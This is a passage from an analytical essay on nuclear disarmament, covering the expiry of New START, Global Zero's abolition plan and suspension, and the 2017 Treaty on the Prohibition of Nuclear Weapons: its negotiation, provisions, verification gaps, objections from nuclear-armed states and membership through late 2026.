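| 2024–2030 | Half of the remaining warheads gone by 2025, all by 2030 | January 2026: the world has about 12,187 warheads. February 2026: New START expires. |

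New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons, so even full compliance left both arsenals far above the Action Plan's figure of 1,000 warheads. In January 2026, the United States had about 3,700 warheads and Russia about 4,400, not counting retired ones.

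To win over enough Republican senators for ratification, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and committed to modernising missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, though Kyl, who had led the bargaining for more money, voted against it.

The spending lasted much longer than New START. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2017 that operating and modernising the American nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over thirty years, before inflation, and Global Zero (2018) put the Trump administration's plans at nearly $2 trillion. The US Navy expects to operate its new missile submarines into the 2080s. Some of the existing submarines and missiles would have been replaced without the treaty because they were wearing out. Still, Obama had committed the country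 to abolition, and he obtained a modest reduction by funding an arsenal meant to last half a century beyond the campaign's 2030 deadline.

Efforts to make further cuts after New START failed before relations with Russia collapsed. In February 2012 one of the campaign's commissions noted in The Simons Foundation's *Global Zero NATO-Russia Commission Report* that progress on reductions had stalled since the treaty's ratification. In Berlin in June 2013, Obama offered to cut deployed strategic warheads by up to a third if Russia did the same. Russian officials objected to American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons, and said that other nuclear powers should join any further cuts. Unlike at the time of Reykjavik, the United States now wanted missile defences mainly against Iran and North Korea, but Moscow still feared they would weaken its ability to retaliate.

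Russia's annexation of Crimea made a new agreement much harder to reach and undermined an assumption behind the campaign's work. *Modernizing U.S. Nuclear Strategy, Force Structure and Posture*, a 2012 report by a Global Zero commission, had argued that mutual deterrence was no longer a cornerstone of relations between Washington and Moscow. It acknowledged that both countries could still destroy each other, but said that "security is mainly a state of mind, not a physical condition". If so, that is a reason for caution about dismantling forces that take decades to replace, since Russian and American attitudes changed within months. In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, a leading member of the Global Zero Commission who had become US defence secretary, called for more spending on the nuclear forces.

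China would have been the main obstacle to the second phase. The Action Plan would have frozen China's arsenal until 2018 and then reduced it, but the arsenal grew from roughly 240 warheads in 2010 to about 620 in January 2026. China refuses to negotiate reductions while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so the plan sensibly called for those two countries to make cuts first. They never completed those cuts, so whether China would then have joined was never tested.

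### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still observe the limits. Without inspections and notifications, the United States found the warhead count difficult to check. CISAC's *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START* reports an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the cap of 1,550 warheads during 2024. Independent estimates suggest it stayed roughly within the cap.

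On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said in an interview, "If it expires, it expires", and expected to negotiate something better (Arms Control Association, *Trump on New START*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without an American answer (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Later that day Trump wrote that experts should work on a new, modernised treaty instead, which *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026) treated as a refusal.

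Trump had some grounds for wanting a different treaty, since New START did not cover Russia's large stock of short-range weapons or any Chinese weapons. Gottemoeller, who had led the American team that negotiated New START, welcomed the idea of a broader treaty but favoured keeping New START's limits for another year in the meantime (*New START ends. But a one-year extension could bring many benefits*, 2026). Keeping the limits would have had little downside for the United States, although it would not have restored inspections by itself.

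Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic moves for six months while the two governments talked. But the Russian newspaper Kommersant found no arms control dialogue under way when those six months ended in August. On 20 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the situation extremely dangerous and urged both countries to resume negotiations, according to Tuổi Trẻ's *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm về*.

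### From 2030 to 2045, and the campaign's suspension

As agreement on deeper cuts became less likely, Global Zero put more effort into making existing arsenals less dangerous. *De-Alerting and Stabilizing the World's Nuclear Force Postures* (2015), the report of a Global Zero commission under the retired American general James Cartwright, addressed the risk of a hasty or mistaken launch. It called on the United States and Russia to take 20 per cent of their nuclear forces off launch-ready alert within a year and all of them within ten years. In 2018 Global Zero published an alternative to the Trump administration's nuclear policy, arguing that far fewer weapons could meet even the Pentagon's requirements for deterrence. The next year Global Zero (2019) defended New START as the last barrier to an arms race. These were worthwhile aims, but they were part of the managed regime that the campaign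 had set out to replace.

The campaign later moved its deadline from 2030 to 2045. Global Zero now wants the United States and Russia to cut to 1,100 warheads each and then, together with China, to 300 each. The other nuclear-armed states would stay below 300. All nine would then negotiate an accord to remove every weapon from military service within two years and dismantle the warheads by 2045. Removing the weapons from service first is an improvement, because governments would give up usable weapons without waiting for slow dismantling. The equal ceiling for China reflects its rise as a third major nuclear power, but China would have to give up more than half its present warheads to meet it.

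In 2022 Global Zero merged with Beyond the Bomb, a grassroots group it had long worked with. In *Consolidation and Redesign*, Global Zero's leaders admitted that "progress has stalled" and described a movement short of money and allies. They wanted to rely less on experts and more on organising and political pressure. The MacArthur Foundation, which by their account provided more than half of all funding for nuclear policy work, was leaving the field. According to the foundation's *Remaining Hopeful Amid Global Security Challenges* (2024), it gave just over $100 million between 2015 and 2020 and another $30 million as it wound down this funding, and made its last grant payments at the end of 2023.

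Global Zero reportedly suspended its operations at about the same time. It confirms the suspension on its fundraising page and attributes it to a year of "financial uncertainty and stress", but gives no date. There is no announcement on its main website, where the latest press release is dated 19 May 2023. That is consistent with a halt at the end of that year, although the site was updated in 2024. The organisation says it is maintaining essential infrastructure in the hope of reviving its work. Its home page, *We Can Eliminate Nuclear Weapons In Our Lifetime*, was still online in June 2026 with the target of zero weapons in 2045.

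## How the 2017 prohibition treaty was made and how it would work

While Global Zero's plan was stalling, a group of governments without nuclear weapons set out to write a treaty banning the weapons, join it themselves, and leave it open for the nuclear-armed states to join later.

The idea for the 2017 treaty took shape after the 2010 NPT review conference, where the five nuclear-weapon states rejected calls for talks on a nuclear weapons convention, a single treaty banning the weapons and detailing how to destroy them. Some disarmament advocates considered negotiating a convention without the five, but later settled on a shorter, less technical ban that they could finish quickly and that would work mainly by changing what governments and voters found acceptable. At their first meeting in 2022, the treaty's members described their aim as "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons",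 according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), which reprints the treaty and its members' decisions.

### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Three conferences helped lead to the treaty. Norway held the first in Oslo in March 2013, Mexico the second in Nayarit in February 2014, and Austria the third in Vienna that December. Delegates discussed what nuclear explosions would do to people, hospitals, food supplies and the climate. The Oslo meeting concluded that no state or international body could cope adequately with the immediate emergency.

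This approach gave non-nuclear states a stronger claim to be heard. Fallout and failed harvests would harm countries that were not fighting, so every government had an interest in preventing a nuclear war. That included countries such as Mexico, which have little to contribute to talks about the balance between American and Russian forces. The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from the conferences in Oslo and Nayarit, though the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna.

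At Nayarit the Mexican chair argued that states usually prohibit a type of weapon before they eliminate it, and that the prohibition helps bring about its elimination. Chemical weapons fit this pattern, but the example is not very encouraging, because governments banned their use in 1925 and agreed to destroy them only in 1993, in a treaty that Washington and Moscow helped to write. Closer models for a nuclear ban were the 1997 landmine and 2008 cluster munition bans, which other countries concluded without the United States, Russia or China. But those weapons mattered much less to their owners' security than nuclear weapons do.

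In Vienna, Austria promised to work "to fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons and invited other governments to join it. The gap was that treaties prohibited biological and chemical weapons everywhere, but nuclear weapons only for some states and in some regions. About two-thirds of the world's countries eventually endorsed the promise, which became known as the Humanitarian Pledge.

### Why the supporters moved to majority voting

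A single state could have blocked the proposal in the Conference on Disarmament or at an NPT review conference. Its supporters therefore took it to the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote and none has a veto.

The Assembly set up a working group, which in August 2016 recommended negotiating a ban in 2017. Australia, an American ally, blocked consensus on the group's report, so the group adopted it by vote. In October the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved negotiations by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. North Korea voted in favour but did not take part in the talks. Norway had hosted the first humanitarian conference, but its government had since changed, and it voted against. The full Assembly confirmed the mandate on 23 December.

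The negotiating conference met in New York for a week in March 2017 and again from 15 June to 7 July, under Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. It too could decide by vote. On the last day 122 countries voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member taking part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* calls the result the first multilateral nuclear disarmament treaty negotiated in more than two decades.

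The supporters also avoided giving any country a veto over the treaty's entry into force by requiring ratification by any fifty countries. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, is still waiting for particular countries to ratify it. Honduras became the fiftieth to ratify the prohibition treaty on 24 October 2020, and it took effect ninety days later, on 22 January 2021. The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

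Majority voting made it possible to adopt the treaty, but it cannot bind a government that stays out. No state with nuclear weapons had to accept the wording, so none helped write the procedure for disarming them.

### The part played by ICAN

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, began in 2007 by campaigning for a nuclear weapons convention and later switched to the simpler ban treaty. Its members lobbied governments to endorse the Humanitarian Pledge, brought survivors of the atomic bombings and of nuclear tests to speak to delegates, and commented on drafts of the treaty. This help mattered most to small countries with few disarmament specialists. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, as MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025) mentions.

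Campaigners helped bring the treaty about, but Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the diplomacy, and governments cast the votes. ICAN connected those governments with one another and with a public argument. It and the International Committee of the Red Cross are now observers on the committee that coordinates the treaty's work between meetings.

### What members may not do

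Article 1 applies the same rules to every party, whereas the NPT divides its parties into two classes. No party may develop, test, produce, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons, or transfer them to or receive them from anyone. The non-nuclear-weapon states had already accepted much of this under the NPT. The main additions are bans on using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, allowing another state to station them on one's territory, and helping or encouraging anyone to do what the treaty forbids.

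The ban on threats is aimed at deterrence. A member government cannot rely on nuclear retaliation, even while its warheads await destruction. The ban on encouragement creates a similar difficulty for countries that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. In September 2020, 56 former leaders and ministers from such countries argued in an open letter that a member could remain in an alliance with a nuclear-armed state. But it would have to stop supporting the alliance's nuclear threats, which in NATO would mean rejecting a central part of the common strategy.

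Some negotiators wanted explicit bans on planning for nuclear war and on financing the production of nuclear weapons. The conference left both bans out of the treaty, though the ban on assistance arguably covers these activities.

### Declarations, inspection and aid to victims

Article 2 requires each party to send the UN Secretary-General a declaration within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for that party. The party must report whether it has nuclear weapons, whether it had any in the past and eliminated them, and whether another state keeps any on its territory. The Secretary-General passes the declarations on to the other parties.

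Article 3 covers inspection in countries that have no weapons to eliminate. They must keep their existing safeguards arrangements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which its inspectors check that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons. A country that lacks the comprehensive agreement required by the NPT must begin talks on one within 180 days and bring it into force within 18 months.

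Many countries have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared activities. A country that has this protocol when it joins the treaty must keep it, but Article 3 does not require other countries to adopt it. The treaty sets a stricter standard for former nuclear-armed states, whose safeguards agreements must give credible assurance that no undeclared nuclear material or activities exist anywhere in the country. This makes some sense, since a state that has already built a bomb could rebuild one more easily, but it leaves the weaker standard in place for a country that might be trying to build its first.

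The treaty was the first on nuclear weapons to include provisions for victims. Under Article 6, a party must provide medical care, rehabilitation and other support to people under its jurisdiction harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Article 7 requires parties to help with this if they can. It also makes any party that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for assisting the countries affected.

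For now this places much of the burden on the countries that suffered the damage. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested its bombs, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States tested theirs, have joined the treaty, but none of the countries responsible for the tests has. The parties have discussed an international trust fund since 2022. Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work* (2025) reports that they were still working on it in March 2025 and hoped to establish it at the 2026 review conference if it proved feasible.

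### Leaving the treaty

The withdrawal terms were among the last points the negotiators settled. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests", much as under the NPT. Most delegations disliked this clause because it let a government judge its own interests and because they thought no security interest could justify nuclear weapons. They accepted it with two restrictions in Article 17. Withdrawal takes twelve months, compared with three under the NPT, and a country that is party to an armed conflict when the twelve months end remains bound until it is no longer party to one.

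The restriction is meant to prevent a government from leaving the treaty in order to use nuclear weapons in a war. It also means a disarmed country under attack could not lawfully rearm until the war was over. A government that thought its survival was at stake would very probably ignore the rule. The treaty sets no penalty for this, and Article 11 only directs parties to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

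### Two routes for a nuclear-armed state

Article 4 sets out how a country with nuclear weapons could join the treaty. The first route is to destroy the weapons before joining. The government would decide when and how fast to disarm, and an international authority would verify only afterwards that its nuclear-weapon programme had permanently ended. This procedure applies to any state that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty. South Africa had dismantled its bombs long before then, so it only had to declare that it had done so.

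The other route is for a country to join the treaty and then destroy its weapons. The country takes them out of operational status immediately and eliminates them under a legally binding plan agreed with the authority. A precise version of this route first appeared in the draft of 27 June 2017, ten days before the vote. For a country that had disarmed before joining, that draft required only a check of its nuclear material. The final text also required verification that the country had eliminated its weapons programme.

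A government that destroyed its weapons before joining could keep a working deterrent until it was ready to give it up. But inspectors would arrive after the warheads were gone, and would have to work out from records and leftover material whether the country had hidden any. If the government joined first, inspectors could follow the process from early on, but the country would have to give up usable weapons on the first day. On either route, a country would disarm regardless of what its rivals did, unlike under the Global Zero plan.

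The treaty left the deadlines to the first Meeting of States Parties, held in Vienna in June 2022. South Africa led the preparatory work on them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The First TPNW Meeting and the Future of the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. The parties allowed at most ten years for destroying an arsenal. They may extend this by up to five years, but only to overcome "unexpected difficulties in the disarmament process", as quoted by SIPRI.

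A country that hosts another state's weapons has much less time and must have them removed within 90 days. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Setting the deadline for nuclear weapon destruction under the TPNW* had suggested a limit of no more than three years. Moving a few dozen bombs out of Germany or Italy within 90 days should be feasible, since the host would not have to dismantle anything, but the bombs would go back to their owner and the number of warheads in the world would stay the same.

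### What France would have to do

Suppose France took the second route and deposited its instrument of accession with the United Nations on 1 January 2027. The treaty would take effect for France 90 days later, and the following deadlines would apply.

| Latest date | What France would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 April 2027 | Take all its nuclear weapons out of operational status and stop threatening to use them |
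| 1 May 2027 | Declare its weapons to the UN Secretary-General |
| 31 May 2027 | Submit a plan for eliminating its weapons and the programme behind them |
| Next regular meeting of the parties, probably in 2028 | Obtain approval for the plan, after negotiating it with the international authority |
| 1 April 2037 | Destroy the last warhead, close or convert the weapons facilities, and begin talks on a new safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
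| 1 October 2038 | Bring that agreement into force, then declare that it has met its obligations |

The 2037 date assumes that the ten years begin when the treaty takes effect for France, which the parties did not specify in their decision. With the longest possible extension, France would have until April 2042 to destroy its arsenal. It would have to report on its progress at every meeting of the parties and should pay for the destruction and the verification.

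The time allowed looks generous, since France would need to dismantle an average of 37 warheads a year to eliminate its 370 or so. It has already decommissioned the plants that produced its fissile material for weapons. Other facilities, including those that make and maintain warheads, would have to close or convert to civil use in a way that France could not easily reverse.

The first day would be much harder for a French government than the following ten years. France keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times. It would have to end these deterrent patrols, although it would still own every warhead. The treaty does not define "operational status", so France and the authority would have to agree on whether bringing the submarines home was enough or the warheads also had to come off the missiles. France would also have to stop the nuclear coordination with Britain that the two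 governments announced in July 2025.

France would take these steps whether or not Russia did anything similar. Article 16 does not allow reservations, so France could not ratify on the condition that Russia also disarm. If relations deteriorated in 2030, France could give notice to leave, but it would remain bound if it was still at war twelve months later. Even a French military operation against insurgents abroad might have that effect, because Article 17 refers simply to "an armed conflict".

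France would also take on duties to the victims of its own nuclear tests, 17 in Algeria and 193 in French Polynesia. Article 6 would cover the Polynesians at once because they are under French jurisdiction. France's responsibility under Article 7 extends only to countries that are parties to the treaty, and Algeria had signed but not ratified it by March 2026.

### The authority that does not exist

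The French timetable depends on a body that the treaty's parties have not yet designated. Article 4 requires them to designate a "competent international authority or authorities" to negotiate each disarmament plan and verify that the state carries it out. If France joined before they had done so, the Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting of the parties to take the necessary decisions. France could submit its plan directly to the parties in the meantime, but it would have no qualified body to negotiate it with.

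At their 2022 meeting the parties noted that the treaty did not yet oblige them to choose an authority, and that more technical work would be the most useful step. They set up a working group and promised to work out what a request for an extension must contain. In a debate transcribed by the United Nations (2025), the group's leaders from Malaysia and New Zealand said work on verification would take many years and listed six further subjects to study. The parties still have to decide how certain they must be that a country has disarmed. New Zealand's representative also said there is little research on what counts as a nuclear weapons programme.

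The working group has examined in some detail one model developed by experts at Princeton University and the UN's disarmament research institute. A disarming state would move all its fissile material, including that inside warheads, into a closed area under IAEA monitoring. Inspectors would then search the rest of the weapons complex to confirm that no fissile material remained there. The state would dismantle its own warheads inside the closed area, and inspectors would measure the material as the state diluted and disposed of it. If the amounts matched what the state had originally declared, the inspectors could conclude that the declared weapons were gone without seeing how they were built.

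This would work better for elimination than for reductions. When two countries agree to keep some warheads, an inspector has to confirm that the object being dismantled is a real warhead, even though its design is secret. The inspector of a state that is giving up everything can instead check that no fissile material remains outside the closed area. The result still depends heavily on whether the original declaration was complete.

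New Zealand also argued that verification under the treaty would be cooperative, unlike arms control between Cold War rivals, because a country that chose to join would want to show that it had disarmed. That is plausible for the government that signs, but the disarmament plan could take ten or fifteen years to complete, and France would hold two or three presidential elections in that time. Its neighbours would want to know that a later president could not keep a few warheads.

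Austria suggested using existing organisations, such as the IAEA, which verified South Africa's disarmament, and the body that runs the test ban's monitoring network, which could become the authority on testing. Giving that body this role seems fairly easy, because the network already operates, but it would cover only one of the treaty's prohibitions. A larger role for the IAEA would need the approval of its governing board, on which nuclear-armed states that oppose the treaty normally sit. In December 2026 members of the treaty were still calling for progress on a verification mechanism, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

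### The convention the negotiators decided against

The older proposal for a nuclear weapons convention would have put much of this machinery into the treaty itself. Groups of lawyers, scientists and physicians drafted a model in 1997, and Costa Rica circulated it at the United Nations. Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted an updated version ten years later.

Under the model convention, the nuclear-armed states would disarm together in five phases. They would take their weapons off alert, withdraw them from deployment, separate the warheads from the missiles and aircraft, disable the warheads, and finally place the fissile material under international control. A new agency would monitor each phase. France could therefore have watched Russia disarm on the same schedule as itself, which the prohibition treaty does not offer.

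The negotiators of 2017 left this out for practical reasons. Detailed rules require knowledge of how each country builds, stores and dismantles its warheads, and the governments with that knowledge had refused to attend. Rules written without them would probably have needed rewriting as soon as one of them wanted to join. Negotiating such rules would also have made the conference much longer. The model convention had been available for twenty years without leading to negotiations, whereas supporters of the short treaty finished it less than seven months after the General Assembly's final vote on the mandate.

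These are good reasons for leaving the technical details until later. They are weaker reasons for omitting any link between one country's disarmament and another's, since the negotiators did not need secret information to write a clause letting several nuclear-armed states join and disarm together. These states could still arrange to ratify on the same day. Article 8 also lets the parties negotiate additional protocols on elimination, which could set a shared schedule and detailed inspection rules. Such a protocol would have to contain most of the model convention, and this time the nuclear-armed states would have to help write it.

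## Why nuclear-armed states reject the prohibition treaty, and what it has changed

On 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France announced that they did not intend to "sign, ratify or ever become party to it". Their joint statement, quoted in TASS's *UK, US, France not to sign nuclear weapons ban treaty*, argued that the treaty "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment" and that joining it was incompatible with deterrence, which they credited with keeping the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. Their main example of those realities was North Korea, as Landry (2017) reported in *122 countries adopt global treaty banning nuclear weapons*. Russia and China had boycotted the talks too, and in October 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states jointly declared that they would not join.

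### Security conditions and deterrence

The United States also issued its own, longer statement, which the blog Pacific Sentinel (2017) reposted. It argued that disarmament would require a transformed security environment, negotiations by consensus that include the states with nuclear weapons, rigorous verification, and "swift and sure enforcement" against violators. On this view, the treaty's supporters were trying to ban the weapons before these conditions existed. As the treaty was about to take effect, NATO's members wrote that the world is not safer if states that challenge the international order have nuclear weapons "but NATO does not".

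This is a good argument against one country disarming alone, which the treaty would require of a nuclear-armed state that joined before its rivals. It is a weaker argument for waiting, since growing arsenals add to the tension. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, rejects waiting altogether. He told reporters in November 2026 that growing instability made elimination "more urgent than ever before", according to Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026). He pointed out that his country had built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. But South Africa destroyed them while its security was improving, which is closer to the American sequence than to his.

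The treaty's members also dispute deterrence itself. Before their meeting in March 2025, Austria coordinated a report on how other countries' nuclear weapons threaten the members' security. The members drew on it in the meeting's outcome document to argue that deterrence "is posited on the very existence of nuclear risk", as Kuramitsu (2025) reported in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*. A nuclear threat deters only if the government making it might carry it out. Relying on deterrence therefore means accepting some chance of nuclear war indefinitely, including for countries that never agreed to it. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at 13, told the 2026 conference that the nuclear-weapon states "keep the world as their hostage" (Jiji Press' *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition*).

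The treaty's members are right that nuclear weapons always carry some risk of nuclear war. But it's unclear whether a world without them would be safer, because the threat of nuclear war may also have prevented large conventional wars, and nobody can measure either effect well. Part of the disagreement is about who bears the risk. The Polish and South Korean governments expect some protection in return for bearing it, while Mexico and Kiribati get very little.

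### Verification

NATO's members complained that the treaty "lacks any rigorous or clear mechanisms for verification". The Dutch delegates took part in the negotiations but voted against the text. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, they cited a similar concern about verification, as well as their obligations to NATO and the possible damage to the NPT.

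The complaint is accurate about disarmament, since the members have yet to designate an authority to verify it. Supporters reply that the detailed rules had to wait for the governments that boycotted the talks, and they can add that the NPT has no procedure for verifying disarmament either. However, the lack of a procedure matters more for the prohibition treaty, because it sets its members a deadline for destroying any nuclear weapons they have, while the NPT only obliges its parties to negotiate.

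The treaty does not let members give up inspections they have already accepted, so critics overstated their case about the inspection of countries without nuclear weapons. In October 2020, as the treaty approached its fiftieth ratification, the United States wrote to governments that had joined and urged them to withdraw, telling them that the treaty "turns back the clock on verification and disarmament", as Click2Houston reported. The negotiators should still have asked for more, since they could have required every member to adopt the Additional Protocol.

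One American objection concerns the treaty's drafting. *Responding to the "Ban"*, an article on New Paradigms Forum, the website of the former US official Christopher Ford, argues that Article 1 would stop a nuclear-armed member from helping to remove and dismantle another country's weapons. The objection is partly right. The treaty bars members from receiving nuclear weapons from anyone, so France, if it joined, could not take Pakistani warheads to a French plant to dismantle them. Such transfers have been useful, as in the 1990s, when Russia took back the Soviet warheads left in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. But France could probably still lawfully send engineers to help dismantle weapons in Pakistan, because that would not help anyone to possess a weapon. The members could also permit transfers for destruction in an additional protocol.

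### The effect on the NPT

While the ban was still under discussion, the American diplomat John Bravaco warned the UN Disarmament Commission that it would come "at enormous cost to the NPT political process" without eliminating a single warhead. He argued that a ban would polarise governments and make consensus harder to reach in every forum, according to Exchange Monitor's *U.S.: Nuke Ban Could Undermine NPT*. NATO calls the NPT "the only credible path to nuclear disarmament" and thinks the prohibition treaty could also weaken the inspection system.

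Supporters answer that the ban carries out Article VI of the NPT and leaves members' obligations under that treaty in place. Members meeting in 2026 again described the two treaties as complementary, according to VietnamPlus.

After nine years there is little sign of the damage that Bravaco predicted. No country has left the NPT in favour of the prohibition treaty. The NPT conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed over Ukraine and Iran, and Inter Press Service noted that the last draft of 2026 made only a few references to the ban. The treaty's effect on polarisation is harder to judge. Relations between the two groups of states are bad, but they were already bad in 2015, before the negotiations began, and frustration with the NPT was one of the reasons for starting the negotiations.

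### Countries that have not joined

A treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017 the three Western nuclear powers said that the ban would not change their legal obligations, according to The Wire. They had reason to say so, because a rule can also become customary international law, which binds states generally, if enough of them follow it and do so because they think the law requires it. A state that objects consistently while the rule is forming is normally exempt. NATO's members therefore put on record their view that the ban is neither evidence of customary law nor a step towards creating it, a position the five nuclear-weapon states had already taken in 2018.

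These objections make it very unlikely that a court would ever hold France or Russia bound by the ban. Few supporters rely on such a ruling. Supporters generally expect governments that have not joined to change their behaviour for political reasons.

### How supporters expect the treaty to work

Supporters expect the treaty to work first through stigma. Most governments would be embarrassed to announce a new biological weapon, but the nuclear-armed states present their arsenals as normal and responsible. Supporters argue that this will be harder to do if most countries treat the weapons as illegal. William Perry, one of the four former officials who had called for abolition in 2007, welcomed the treaty as a step towards "delegitimizing nuclear war as an acceptable risk", though he acknowledged that it could not eliminate existing weapons.

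The next step is pressure on countries and companies that help maintain the arsenals. Voters in Germany or the Netherlands might ask why their air forces train to drop American bombs. Banks and pension funds might stop financing the companies that make missiles. The treaty would also outlast the governments that oppose it, so a future British prime minister who wanted to disarm could join an existing ban. If Britain joined, a later government that wanted to rearm would have to give twelve months' notice and explain why.

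American officials took at least part of this theory seriously. In October 2016, before the General Assembly voted on whether to negotiate a ban, the United States circulated a paper urging its NATO allies to vote no. The paper warned that a ban could interfere with joint nuclear planning and with the movement of nuclear forces through allied territory, even if the United States never joined. That warning is compatible with the claim that the ban would achieve nothing only if the treaty can weaken alliances without reducing arsenals, which is roughly what NATO fears.

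The pressure would also be uneven. It works through elections, newspapers and shareholders, which have much more influence over policy in Britain than in Russia, China or North Korea. If the theory worked as its supporters expect, Western arsenals would come under pressure first. Supporters reply that the treaty's members have condemned nuclear threats by any country, and that stigma can affect authoritarian governments through the countries whose goodwill those governments want.

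Campaigners have one promising example of the treaty members' influence. In June 2022, after Russia had made nuclear threats over Ukraine, the members condemned "any and all nuclear threats". That November G20 leaders, meeting in Bali, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", wording that Russia, China, India and the United States all accepted. The members may have had some influence on this. But China and India had their own reasons to discourage a nuclear war, and in November 2024 Russia revised its doctrine to widen the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons.

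### Support among voters

Three American political scientists, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, have tested whether the public would support joining the treaty and whether governments could weaken that support. For their study of Japan, published in the *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament* in 2020, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,333 people. Some respondents answered without further information, while others first read arguments against the treaty or messages about what other people thought of it. The researchers assigned the groups at random, so they could attribute differences in people's answers to what they had read.

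About 75 per cent of respondents initially supported joining, roughly 18 per cent opposed it and 7 per cent were undecided. The counter-arguments reduced support, but a majority remained in favour. A similar experiment with more than 1,200 Americans, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2022, also found majority support, which fell when people read criticisms like those their government had made.

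The experiments show that the official arguments persuade some people, but probably not enough in Japan to produce a majority against the treaty. They are weaker evidence of how much support a government would lose by staying out. A respondent can favour the treaty and still vote on taxes or pensions, and Japanese voters have repeatedly returned governments that refuse to join. A questionnaire also can't reproduce a real campaign over membership, in which the United States might publicly question its defence commitments.

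Support for joining the treaty also depends on how the choice is worded. Michal Onderco and colleagues surveyed the Dutch public and found much more enthusiasm for joining together with NATO allies and nuclear-armed states than for joining alone, which is the only option the Netherlands has at present. People who like the idea of a world without nuclear weapons do not necessarily want their own country to go first.

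### Membership and the missing allies

At the end of November 2026, the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together just over half the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The 26 are countries that have signed but not yet ratified. Some sources give totals above 90 because they also include signatories that later ratified. In mid-September, the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026) counted 75 parties and 25 signatories in *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*. One new signature that autumn would account for the difference, and supporters usually hold a signing ceremony at the General Assembly in late September.

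The treaty's growth has slowed considerably. It had fifty ratifications in October 2020, about 65 parties by its first meeting in June 2022, and 73 by March 2025, but it added only two in the following twenty months. Many of the remaining signatories face no strong opposition at home and have not finished the paperwork, but the larger gap in membership is among countries that rely on extended deterrence. In 2017 the United States could say that none of its allies that rely on it this way had supported the final text, and none has joined since.

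Sweden and Switzerland both voted for the treaty in 2017 but have not joined it. The US defence secretary, James Mattis, reportedly warned Sweden that signing could harm military cooperation. Sweden decided in 2019 not to sign, and it joined NATO in 2024. The Swiss government has declined to join the treaty more than once. These cases count against the theory of change, because both countries had strong disarmament movements and neither belonged to a nuclear alliance when it decided.

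For a few years, attending as an observer looked like a compromise between joining the treaty and rejecting it. Germany, Norway and Belgium did not intend to join, but they sent observers to the meetings of 2022 and 2023. In March 2025 all three stayed away. Albania was the only NATO member present, and its delegation left after the first day. Kuramitsu reports that a NATO diplomat told the Hiroshima newspaper Chugoku Shimbun that the allies had consulted one another before deciding to stay away. Two days after the meeting opened, Emmanuel Macron said he was willing to discuss extending French nuclear protection to European partners. The meeting drew 55 parties and 31 observer states, while 18 parties did not attend.

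Japan also stayed away from the Review Conference, despite considerable pressure at home. The 2024 Nobel Peace Prize had gone to Nihon Hidankyo, the main organisation of atomic bomb survivors, and its supporters had hoped that this would persuade the government at least to observe. Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi announced the decision not to attend on 24 November 2026. *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026) reports that the government of Sanae Takaichi is considering an emergency exception to Japan's long-standing ban on bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Japan was probably the ally whose policy was most likely to change because of voters' sympathy for the treaty, but that sympathy has not been enough.

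### Banks and pension funds

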